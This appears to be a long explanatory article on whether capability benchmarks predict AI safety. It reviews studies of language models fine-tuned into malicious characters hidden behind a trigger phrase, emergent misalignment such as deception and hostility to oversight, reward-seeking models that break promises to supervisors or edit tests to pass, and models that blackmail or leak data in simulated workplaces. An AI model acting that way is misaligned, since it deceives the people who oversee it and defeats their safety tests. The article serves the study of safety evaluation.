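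On ImageNet, the supervised models were more accurate and better calibrated. On the renditions, the CLIP models were more accurate but worse calibrated. They were overconfident, while the supervised models were slightly underconfident. Knowing that a model was trained with CLIP isn't enough to predict its calibration either. An earlier study reached different conclusions about CLIP, and Vishniakov and colleagues suspect this is because it used OpenAI's original models, while they used models from OpenCLIP, a separate project.

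The result on types of mistake is easy to misread. The researchers used photographs that people had annotated with 16 factors, such as unusual pose, darkness or an object blocking the view, and computed for each factor

error ratio = (error rate on images with the factor) / (overall error rate).

The supervised models' overall error rate is 14.5%, and the CLIP transformer's is 33%. If they got 29% and 49.5% of the dark photographs wrong, respectively, their ratios of dark-photograph error to overall error would be 2 and 1.5. CLIP would then look more robust to darkness while making far more mistakes on dark photographs. The ratio is useful for finding a model's particular weaknesses, but not for choosing a model for that task.

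All four models had their highest error ratio on objects with an unusual texture. The CLIP transformer relied on shape the most, but it still followed shape in only 46.4% of its decisions on the mixed images. Whether relying on texture is a weakness depends on the task. Skin lesions consist largely of texture, so a model that relies on it might suit the hospital better than its reputation suggests.

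Vishniakov and colleagues left out self-supervised models because these behaved much like supervised ones in preliminary tests. They suggest that the similarity may come from fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, which many of their tests required. If so, fine-tuning on the hospital's own photographs might also reduce the differences between SwAV and the supervised network.

### A malicious character with the same MMLU score

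Researchers can fine-tune copies of a single language model on different data and measure how capability and behaviour change. The copies share an architecture and all their earlier training.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, two models already trained as assistants. They collected ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, 6,000 for each subject. GPT-5 then wrote answers in the voice of an assistant that wants to cause suffering. Other datasets used a flattering assistant and one that confidently makes things up. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned models on wrong answers written without such a character.

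Training on the malicious data left MMLU scores almost unchanged but made both models express clear intentions to harm people, even in reply to harmless questions. Training on the data with wrong answers lowered MMLU scores across subjects but produced almost no malicious intent. Ranking these versions by MMLU would therefore have put the one trained on malicious data above the one trained on wrong answers.

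The researchers then tried to obtain usable instructions for 100 harmful requests, by wrapping each request in a prompt that suited the character. This table shows how often they succeeded:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Malicious | Flattering | Fabricating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The researchers also hid the malicious character behind a trigger phrase by training the models on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with the phrase and 500 good answers to questions without it. With the trigger and a suitable prompt, attacks on the malicious versions succeeded 89% of the time for Llama and 95% for Qwen. Without the trigger, the same versions refused 95% and 97% of harmful requests. Like MMLU, a safety test that didn't include the trigger would have missed the problem.

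These experiments show that two models can have nearly the same MMLU score and very different dispositions. They can't show how often this happens among released models, because ordinary developers don't train assistants to be cruel. The definition of misalignment also covers only an intention to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. It excludes answers that are simply wrong, even though following mistaken medical advice may harm a patient just as much as following malicious advice.

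### When lost ability looks like lost safety

An unchanged MMLU score suggests that a model has kept its knowledge, but it doesn't establish that the model still writes sensible answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that failure to write sensible answers can distort safety results. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Two of the tasks, ARC and BoolQ, require a single letter or word as the answer.

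Accuracy on these tasks rose quickly, but some of the models began to answer everything in the same way. They might reply with a single letter even when asked how to commit a crime. Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these replies unsafe. A single letter can't help anyone commit a crime, so these labels reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. Measured harm also tended to rise as the models' text became less coherent.

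Judging meaningless answers as unsafe can create a false correlation between capability and safety. Suppose fine-tuning makes 30% of a model's answers meaningless, and the judge labels half of those unsafe. The measured harm rate rises by 15 percentage points even if the model is no more likely to help with anything dangerous. In a panel containing several damaged models, the less capable ones would appear less safe. Accuracy on a multiple-choice fine-tuning task would not reveal the damage, because a model that answers every question with a letter can still score very well.

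Changing the judge can also change the conclusion. After fine-tuning on general instructions, where meaningless answers were unlikely, Llama Guard's harm ratings did not match another model's judgements of whether the answers complied with the request. A model can comply with a sensitive request by giving a harmless general explanation, so the two measures should sometimes differ.

This problem probably has little effect on the jailbreak results of Su and colleagues, who counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained instructions that someone could use. It could affect their general misalignment score more, because that score relies on one judge model, although their examples of malicious answers are coherent.

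### Testing whether the training data is responsible

The malicious fine-tuning is an extreme case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated ones. In the experiment that made the effect known, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to recommend violence and theft in response to questions that had nothing to do with code.

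*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark designed to separate such changes from lost ability. The researchers fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets, such as incorrect financial advice, that are known to cause emergent misalignment, and compared each model's answers before and after. The test has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours and leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning data. Two judge models scored the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent answers.

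For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. If fine-tuning itself damaged the models, the controls should have deteriorated as well. The researchers express each change as a share of the room left for deterioration:

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*),

where *r* is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 60% to 76% gives Δ = 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. These are the averages:

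| Behaviour | Bad answers | Good answers (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to humans or their oversight | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |

The controls barely changed, apart from becoming less deceptive. A model that has lost knowledge could appear to misbehave in four of the behaviours, including hallucination. The average shift in these four was 0.261 with bad answers and −0.023 with good ones. Average scores in science questions, mathematics and instruction following fell by 1.36 points with bad answers and rose by 0.14 points with good ones.

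The pairs shared prompts and settings, and their changes in capability were similar, although the researchers did not select them for equal capability loss. A difference of 1.5 points is too small to explain such a large difference in behaviour, especially since the size of a capability change correlated only weakly with the shift in each of the four behaviours (between −0.04 and −0.27). The content of the answers is therefore the likely cause.

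Ministral-3-14B became considerably worse after training on the secure-code control, with a shift of 0.275. This was the only control whose prompts differed from those in its matching dataset, so training on code of any kind may have caused some of the damage.

The effect also varied greatly among the eight models. Averaged over the 13 datasets, Gemma-3-12B gained 1.3 points of capability and had a deception shift of 0.587. Ministral-3-14B had the largest overall shift, 0.565, but also lost 6.7 points of capability, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method reached less of that model's unusual architecture, so this result may not mean that its good behaviour is especially durable. They trained each combination only once, so another random seed might have changed the models' order.

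Gemma-3-12B is the most troubling case for someone reading a leaderboard, because a fine-tuned version would appear next to the original or slightly above it, with nothing to indicate that it deceives people more often. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how easily it was corrupted, but eight models are too few to establish whether models that start out more capable are easier or harder to corrupt.

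They also found that models with the same safety score can behave differently, just as models with the same capability score can. The usual test for emergent misalignment has eight questions and is scored by how many answers are misaligned. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on this test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight behaviours. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on faulty mathematics both averaged zero on the test, but those trained on code had become more discriminatory and those trained on mathematics more deceptive.

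Models from fine-tuning experiments may not resemble the ones that companies release. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models often contradict themselves when asked the same question several times, even when the question is neither ambiguous nor trivial, while frontier models rarely do. In EMERGE, the share of sensible answers fell in all eight models, by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. These experiments are good evidence that models with similar capabilities can have different dispositions, but they are a weak basis for predicting how a commercial model will behave.

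### Following one model through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also leave a model's motives underspecified. Suppose one model tries to do what its developers want, and another tries to produce whatever the grader (the automatic process that scores its answers) rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both models behave identically and earn the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other.

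*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training.

Telling a model what the grader wants in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may suspect a test. The researchers instead fine-tuned two copies of each stage on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and that some other authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If *f* is the behaviour, the measure is

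gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f*) − (rate of *f* when the other authority wants *f*).

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. Setting the authorities against each other matters because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader wants.

In most of the tests, *f* was a harmless choice of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stage to the late one. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. When the comparison was between two authorities other than the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. If the later stages were simply better at absorbing the documents, every gap should have widened, so this explanation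 is less likely.

The researchers then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

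Whether the early-stage or late-stage model is more honest depends on what the model believes about the grader. When the models had learned that the grader rewards finishing, the late-stage model broke its promise more than twice as often as the early-stage one. When they had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it did so less than half as often. The honesty ranking reversed between the two conditions, so no capability score could predict it in both. A second test, in which the models were under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

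The percentages do not estimate everyday behaviour. With either set of documents, the early-stage model broke its promise much less often than it did originally, possibly because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The late-stage model broke its promise about as often with the documents saying that the grader rewards finishing as it did originally.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, gives an example in which a user asks a late version of the model for a random odd number. The prompt also contains a stray block of data mentioning a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

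Further evidence comes from two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one style of programming, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 points for the version that cheats.

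The o3 study compares stages of training, not benchmark scores. Models from later stages of a run like this would normally be more capable, so the results suggest that capability and reward-seeking can rise together, but the study doesn't measure how strongly they are correlated. The results also come from one run, before the safety training a released model would receive.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, applying the method before and after the model's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Such training may therefore not automatically produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could also mean that the documents didn't suit that model.

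### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training runs may also differ in how strongly they encourage reward-seeking. If a developer runs 1,000 rounds of reinforcement learning on one type of task, a trick that works only on that task could be rewarded in every round. If the developer splits those rounds evenly across 100 types of task, each such trick can be rewarded in only ten rounds, but working out what the grader checks can still be rewarded in all 1,000. More variety therefore helps general strategies compete with specialised ones. But doing the task as intended is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't determine whether a model becomes honest or reward-seeking.

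*Physics of RL* studies reward-seeking in a deliberately simple mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking that is very rare at the start can become dominant by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

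Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general theory, trait selection decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The theory predicts that with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

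If the prediction holds, two models could have equal benchmark scores and equal amounts of reinforcement learning, yet differ in reward-seeking because one was trained on a wider range of tasks. The developer would know how varied the training was, but a buyer looking at a leaderboard would not. The prediction is about the variety of training, so it doesn't imply that a higher-ranked model will always be more reward-seeking.

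A model may also seek reward only in situations that look graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus on tasks that were easy to cheat on. The model learned to cheat, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers added a visible grader and told the model it would be graded, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused to do.

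Trial results for a model like this could mislead the hospital. If the trial looks like an exam, the model might behave badly in ways that patients would never encounter, or behave well only until its inputs stop looking like an exam.

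## How to test a claimed link between rank and safety

A vendor might tell a hospital that its model is safer than a rival's because it ranks higher on a capability benchmark. The hospital could collect scores for many models and check whether higher-ranked ones are usually safer. The result would depend on which ranking, safety test and models it chose, and on whether it compared models trained with the same method or with different ones.

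*Safety, or Just Capability?* is a useful example because it reports how its results changed with these choices. The researchers tested up to 22 language models from nine developers, then added about 20 more to part of the study. They grouped the models by developer instead of by training method, so the study illustrates every step of the test except the last, forecasting how models trained by a new method will behave.

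### Choosing the ranking

The researchers' capability score is the average of standardised results on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Every model answered the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions. The researchers ran the tests themselves instead of using developers' published scores, which may come from different procedures.

A ranking also depends on the mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an experiment that repeatedly assembled 1,000-question tests using four different mixes of subjects. Changing the mix altered the models' scores and ranks, and could change which model a user would select.

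Some models may also rank higher because they are more familiar with a type of question. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, but the two rankings became much more similar after every model was trained briefly on each task. This matters when comparing training methods because one may give models more practice with exam questions than another.

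Researchers should choose the ranking before they see the safety results. If they try several and report the one with the highest correlation, that correlation will sometimes be high by chance alone. The audit's researchers wrote down their hypotheses before each stage of data collection. But nobody independently recorded when, and they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all their analyses exploratory.

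### Choosing the safety measure

A safety test should not give a good score to a model that makes no safety judgements at all. R-Judge, one of the tests in the audit, fails this check. It shows a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each record is safe or unsafe. Its headline score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches.

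Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, yet its F1 was only 0.702. A hospital that used F1 to choose a model for monitoring its other AI systems could end up with one that flags everything as unsafe.

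Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It averages recall and specificity (the share of harmless records that the model labels safe), so a model that always answers "unsafe" scores only 0.5.

The choice of measure also affects whether capability seems to predict safety. These are rank correlations for 20 models, all calculated from the same answers to R-Judge:

| R-Judge measure | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
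|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A vendor could use the first row to argue that capable models are better at recognising danger, but the last row gives little reason to expect these models to raise fewer false alarms.

Invalid answers can distort a safety score too. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid response to only 116 of 300 items, and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Its score rises to 73.7% if every invalid response counts as safe, and falls to 12.3% if every one counts as a successful attack. More capable models tended to give more valid responses (ρ = 0.55), so the way invalid ones are scored could create or remove a correlation between safety and capability. The audit's main conclusions held under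 either rule.

More basically, many safety tests count failures without measuring how harmful each one is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those justify their scale. On a pass-or-fail test, a model that gives mildly rude answers could get the same score as one that gives lethal advice.

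They also found that 89% of the tests use a fixed set of data. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have trained on those questions, which could make safety appear to rise with capability. In addition, 68% of the tests use only single exchanges, so they provide little evidence of how a model behaves when someone gradually persuades it over a long conversation. And 81% cover only known risks, so a high score is weak evidence about problems nobody has thought to test.

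Average refusal rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of each kind of request that a model doesn't refuse by how common that kind is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which make up about 0.05% of real queries, and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism, which make up about 0.79%. By their formula, the model would fail to refuse a request about self-harm about once in 91,000 queries and one about violence or extremism about once in 650. (Their table gives a higher rate for violence and extremism than the formula does.) Two models with the same average refusal rate could therefore expose users to very different amounts of harm.

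Even a sound safety test may not represent safety in general. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four tests of AI agents. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on a test of harmful tasks and on one of breaking rules to meet targets, but the safest on a test of hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the fewest rules to meet targets, but every hidden-instruction attack on it succeeded.

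Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement among several rankings to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10 for the four tests. That figure probably overstates the disagreement, because one test scored 10 of the 11 models in the calculation at zero and so could hardly rank them. But the reversals on the other tests are large, so a claim that capability predicts "safety" is hard to defend unless it specifies which kind.

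Two tests can also rank models similarly just because they share a scoring format. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). If a multiple-choice capability test correlates with a multiple-choice safety test, researchers should check whether the correlation holds when models write their own answers.

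### Assembling the panel

A small panel of models can easily produce a strong correlation by chance. With seven models, the audit found a correlation of −0.64 between clearing harmless records on R-Judge and refusing or failing at harmful tasks on another test, AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what unrelated rankings would produce.

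Eighteen models are not many either. Removing a single developer's models moved the estimate to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a relation that really exists. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation ρ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of models needed is roughly

*n* = 3 + [2.8/artanh(ρ)]²,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. A correlation of 0.62 requires about 18 models, one of 0.4 about 47, and one of 0.2 about 194. The audit's researchers also put the smallest correlation that 18 models could reliably reveal at 0.62, and estimated that such a panel would detect a correlation of 0.4 only about 35% of the time. A result that is "not significant" in a panel of this size is therefore weak evidence that capability and safety are unrelated.

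A comparison of only five models is very unlikely to detect a link between rank and safety. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what language models leave out of medical answers, compared the intensity of five models' safety training with one of its measures of omission. The correlation was 0.10, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.85. Only a correlation above 0.90 would have been statistically significant.

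These calculations assume that the models are independent of one another. Models from the same developer often share data and training, so 20 models from four developers may provide much less information than 20 unrelated ones. The audit's researchers therefore also calculated intervals by resampling whole developers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) resamples models instead of pairs for a similar reason, because its 703 pairs come from only 38 models. A study of training methods should likewise not count ten slightly different versions of one model as ten separate tests of a method.

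The choice of models in a panel matters as much as their number. Suppose every self-supervised model in a panel is larger than the supervised ones and has trained on more photographs. If the self-supervised models are safer, the cause could be the training method, the model size or the amount of data. No calculation can separate these causes unless the panel also includes some small self-supervised models or large supervised ones.

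Developers also differ in several ways at once, including their data, post-training and views on what a model should refuse. If one developer uses reinforcement learning heavily and employs a large safety team, its models can make reinforcement learning look safe.

Researchers can partly address this by recording these choices and including them in the analysis. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) does this for capability. It uses a database of the size, architecture and training data mix of openly available models released between 2019 and 2024, and trains regression models to predict benchmark results from these features. A similar database could include safety scores. But regression can separate the effects of two choices only if they vary at least partly independently, and many companies don't disclose their training data.

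A better panel would include models trained with each method at several sizes on the same data, with each run repeated using different random seeds. This is practical for small image networks. For large language models, the closest practical substitute is a release like Olmo 3, which includes variants of one base model.

### Pooled and within-method correlations

Pooling groups can reverse a relation that holds within every group, as in the opening example of methods X and Y. This is called Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, 84% of men and 78% of women were admitted. Yet both faculties admitted women at a higher rate than men, 97% against 91% in one and 33% against 20% in the other. Women had the lower overall rate because a larger share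 of them applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants.

Pooling can also hide a relation completely, as in these six invented models, where rank 1 is the most capable or the safest:

| Model | Training method | Capability rank | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 1 | 3 |
| B | X | 2 | 5 |
| C | Y | 3 | 1 |
| D | X | 4 | 6 |
| E | Y | 5 | 2 |
| F | Y | 6 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 34, so the pooled correlation is 1 − 204/210 = 0.03. But between any two models trained with the same method, the more capable one is always safer. The pooled figure is near zero because the Y models tend to be safer despite being less capable.

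To combine the within-method results into one figure, researchers can use a technique that Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe for repeated measurements of the same people. It fits parallel lines, one for each person, with the same slope but different heights. With training methods in place of people, this amounts to subtracting each method's average from its models' scores before correlating them:

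*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*ₘ)(*y* − *ȳ*ₘ) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*ₘ)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*ₘ)²].

Here *x* and *y* are a model's capability and safety, and *x̄*ₘ and *ȳ*ₘ are the averages for models trained by its method. The formula gives 0.93 for the ranks in the table. It pools all the models, so it needs fewer from each method than separate correlations would. But it estimates only one common slope, so if safety rises with capability under one method and falls under another, the result may be close to zero even though both relations are strong.

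The pooled results in *Safety, or Just Capability?* depend on which outcome is measured. The researchers measured task success on 40 simulated customer service tasks from a retailer. For one safety outcome, they put models in fictional workplaces and recorded how often, over 100 decisions, the models avoided blackmailing someone or leaking confidential information. Mistral-Large blackmailed someone or leaked information 85% of the time, and o3-mini did so 1% of the time. Positive correlations mean that more capable models did better.

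| Outcome | Models | Correlation with capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 20 | +0.60 | not reported (*p* = 0.005) |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaking | 21 | −0.44 | −0.85 to +0.09 |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaking | 40 | −0.16 | −0.54 to +0.22 |

In the original panel, more capable models did the job better but tended to behave worse in the fictional workplaces. The difference between these two correlations is better established than the negative correlation between capability and behaviour. Among the 20 models with both results, the difference was −1.00, with an interval from −1.48 to −0.49.

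The negative correlation became much weaker in the larger panel. Among the 19 new models alone, it was +0.07. But the larger panel's interval still includes −0.44, and the interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78. We can't tell from these data whether newer models follow a different pattern or whether the first 21 models gave an unusually negative result by chance.

Within developers, the correlations differ even more:

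| Developer | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

The averages are fairly close to zero, but capability could still be related to safety within each developer's models. The relation might be positive at OpenAI and negative at Mistral, and the average would then describe neither. It might also be absent everywhere, with the variation due to chance. With four models, two unrelated rankings will be exactly opposite one time in 24, so even Mistral's −1.00 is weak evidence.

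Models of similar capability from different developers differed considerably in how well they avoided blackmail and leaking. The scores were 0.99 for o3-mini, 0.70 for Grok-4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. A model's developer may therefore be a better predictor of its behaviour than its benchmark scores, although this doesn't show which of the developer's choices made the difference.

A relation that exists only between groups can still be real. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared models' confidence with how much their answers depended on the reasoning they had written out. The two measures had a correlation of −0.97 across language averages, but −0.01 within each language. According to the paper, a cause affecting a whole language, such as a model's poorer knowledge of it, would produce this pattern. If training methods showed a similar pattern, the pooled relation would help a developer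 choose a method, but it wouldn't help a buyer choose between two models trained the same way.

The panel of 11 image networks tested on corrupted photographs included only two networks from one method. A panel like this can suggest a difference between methods, but two networks are too few to show how rank relates to robustness within that method.

### Adjusting for capability

Two safety tests may agree only because capable models do well on both. Partial rank correlation estimates how far they would still agree after accounting for capability. The audit's researchers calculated it as follows:

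1. Rank the models on the first safety test, the second safety test and capability.
2. Fit a line that predicts each model's rank on the first test from its capability rank, and record by how much the actual rank differs from the prediction. These differences are the residuals.
3. Do the same for the second test.
4. Calculate Spearman's correlation between the two sets of residuals.
5. Shuffle one set of residuals many times (99,999 in the audit) and count how often chance gives a correlation at least as large.

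If step 4 uses Pearson's correlation instead, there is a simple formula:

ρ(*x*, *y* given *c*) = (ρₓᵧ − ρₓ𝒸 ρᵧ𝒸) / √[(1 − ρₓ𝒸²)(1 − ρᵧ𝒸²)],

where *x* and *y* are the safety tests and *c* is capability. If the tests have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.7 with capability, the adjusted correlation is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. Almost all of their agreement came from capability.

Adjusting for capability can also make a correlation appear. If two tests are uncorrelated, but one correlates with capability at +0.6 and the other at −0.4, their adjusted correlation is about 0.33. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, point out that controlling for another variable can reverse, weaken or strengthen an association. An adjusted figure is therefore not automatically closer to the truth than a raw one, so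 researchers should report both.

In the audit, the adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test was +0.72 among 19 models, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when the researchers resampled developers. Something other than exam knowledge therefore links the two tests, probably because both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaking was only +0.13, so there is little evidence that it measures good behaviour more broadly.

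Results for R-Judge were less stable. Among the 18 models with complete results, its adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaking was +0.41 using specificity, +0.19 using balanced accuracy and −0.46 using recall. None of these correlations was statistically significant, and a researcher who looked at only one could plausibly argue for either a positive or a negative link.

Adjusting for capability removes only the effect of the capability that researchers measured. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning in exams, so after adjusting for those scores, the results of two agent tests might still agree because some models are better at using tools. Shi and colleagues' robustness results show the same problem in image models, where adjusting for ImageNet accuracy alone made some models look much more robust than a fuller adjustment did.

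Whether to adjust safety scores for capability depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a model wants the safer one, even if it is safer because it is more capable, so it should start with the raw safety scores. A researcher asking whether self-supervision improves safety by some route other than capability needs the adjusted comparison. If self-supervision makes models safer partly by making them more capable, adjustment will remove that part of its benefit.

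### Do the correlations describe the test or the models?

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) used the correlations from *Safetywashing* to argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that don't shrink as models become more capable. A reader, shash42, objected that the correlations mostly describe how AI has developed so far, not the tests themselves. More capable models usually come out later, when developers also know more about safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without either causing the other.

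The objection also applies to negative correlations. More capable models know more about dangerous chemistry, but if developers start removing that knowledge from their best models, the correlation on the same test could reverse. Someone could also deliberately lower a correlation by including more models with special safety training in the sample.

adamk agreed that a correlation is not a fixed property of a test. It depends on the capability benchmarks and on the models, and it may not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. He defended the correlations as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models improve. An earlier draft of the paper had put more emphasis on "model classes", meaning models produced with the same mix of techniques, and he thought the method made most sense within one class or even one family of models.

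This reply is reasonable, but a correlation within one class doesn't show whether a model made with another recipe will be safer at the same capability, which is what matters most when comparing training methods. It can still help a developer predict what will happen if it scales up its current recipe. However, the audit's results suggest that restricting the panel to one developer doesn't guarantee a stable answer, because the correlations had different signs and each was based on only a few models.

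Another reader, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much a safety score changes. If the best and worst models differ by only half a point, capability could predict their order perfectly and still make no practical difference. The size of the expected improvement matters more to the hospital than the correlation, so a study should report both.

### Forecasting a method left out of the fit

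A claim that capability predicts safety across training methods should work for a method that played no part in establishing the relation. To test this, researchers set aside every model trained by one method and fit a line to the others:

predicted safety = *a* + *b* × capability.

Researchers use the fitted line to forecast the safety score of each model they set aside, compare the forecasts with the actual scores, and repeat the procedure for every other training method. If the capability score helps predict safety, the forecasts should be more accurate than guessing the average safety score of the models used to fit the line.

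Correlation alone is not enough to judge the result, because predictions can rank models correctly and still be far from their actual scores. Suppose models trained by methods X and Y fit the line safety = 40 + 0.5 × capability, and three models trained by method Z have capability scores of 60, 70 and 80. The line predicts safety scores of 70, 75 and 80, but the actual scores are 50, 55 and 60. The ranking is correct, but every prediction is 20 points too high. A buyer who relied on the line would expect the most capable Z model to be safer than an X model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 70, when it scores 10 points lower on safety.

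The number of training methods limits how much this test can show. Forty models trained by two methods still allow only two tests of whether the relation carries over to a new method. The methods should also differ substantially, because predicting results for one contrastive method from several others is little evidence that the relation holds for a model trained on captions.

In the audit, the researchers repeatedly removed one developer's models and recalculated the correlations. The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge's F1 stayed between 0.72 and 0.82 whichever developer they removed. This shows that no single developer produced the relation, but the researchers didn't use the remaining models to predict the removed models' scores.

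Before collecting the last batch of results on blackmail and leaking, the researchers also predicted in writing that the correlation with capability in the enlarged panel would fall between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded the original −0.44. The estimate of −0.16 was in the predicted range, but its interval did not exclude −0.44. The prediction was easier than it sounds, because they already had results for 27 of the 40 models. Forecasting how often each new model would blackmail or leak would have been a harder test.

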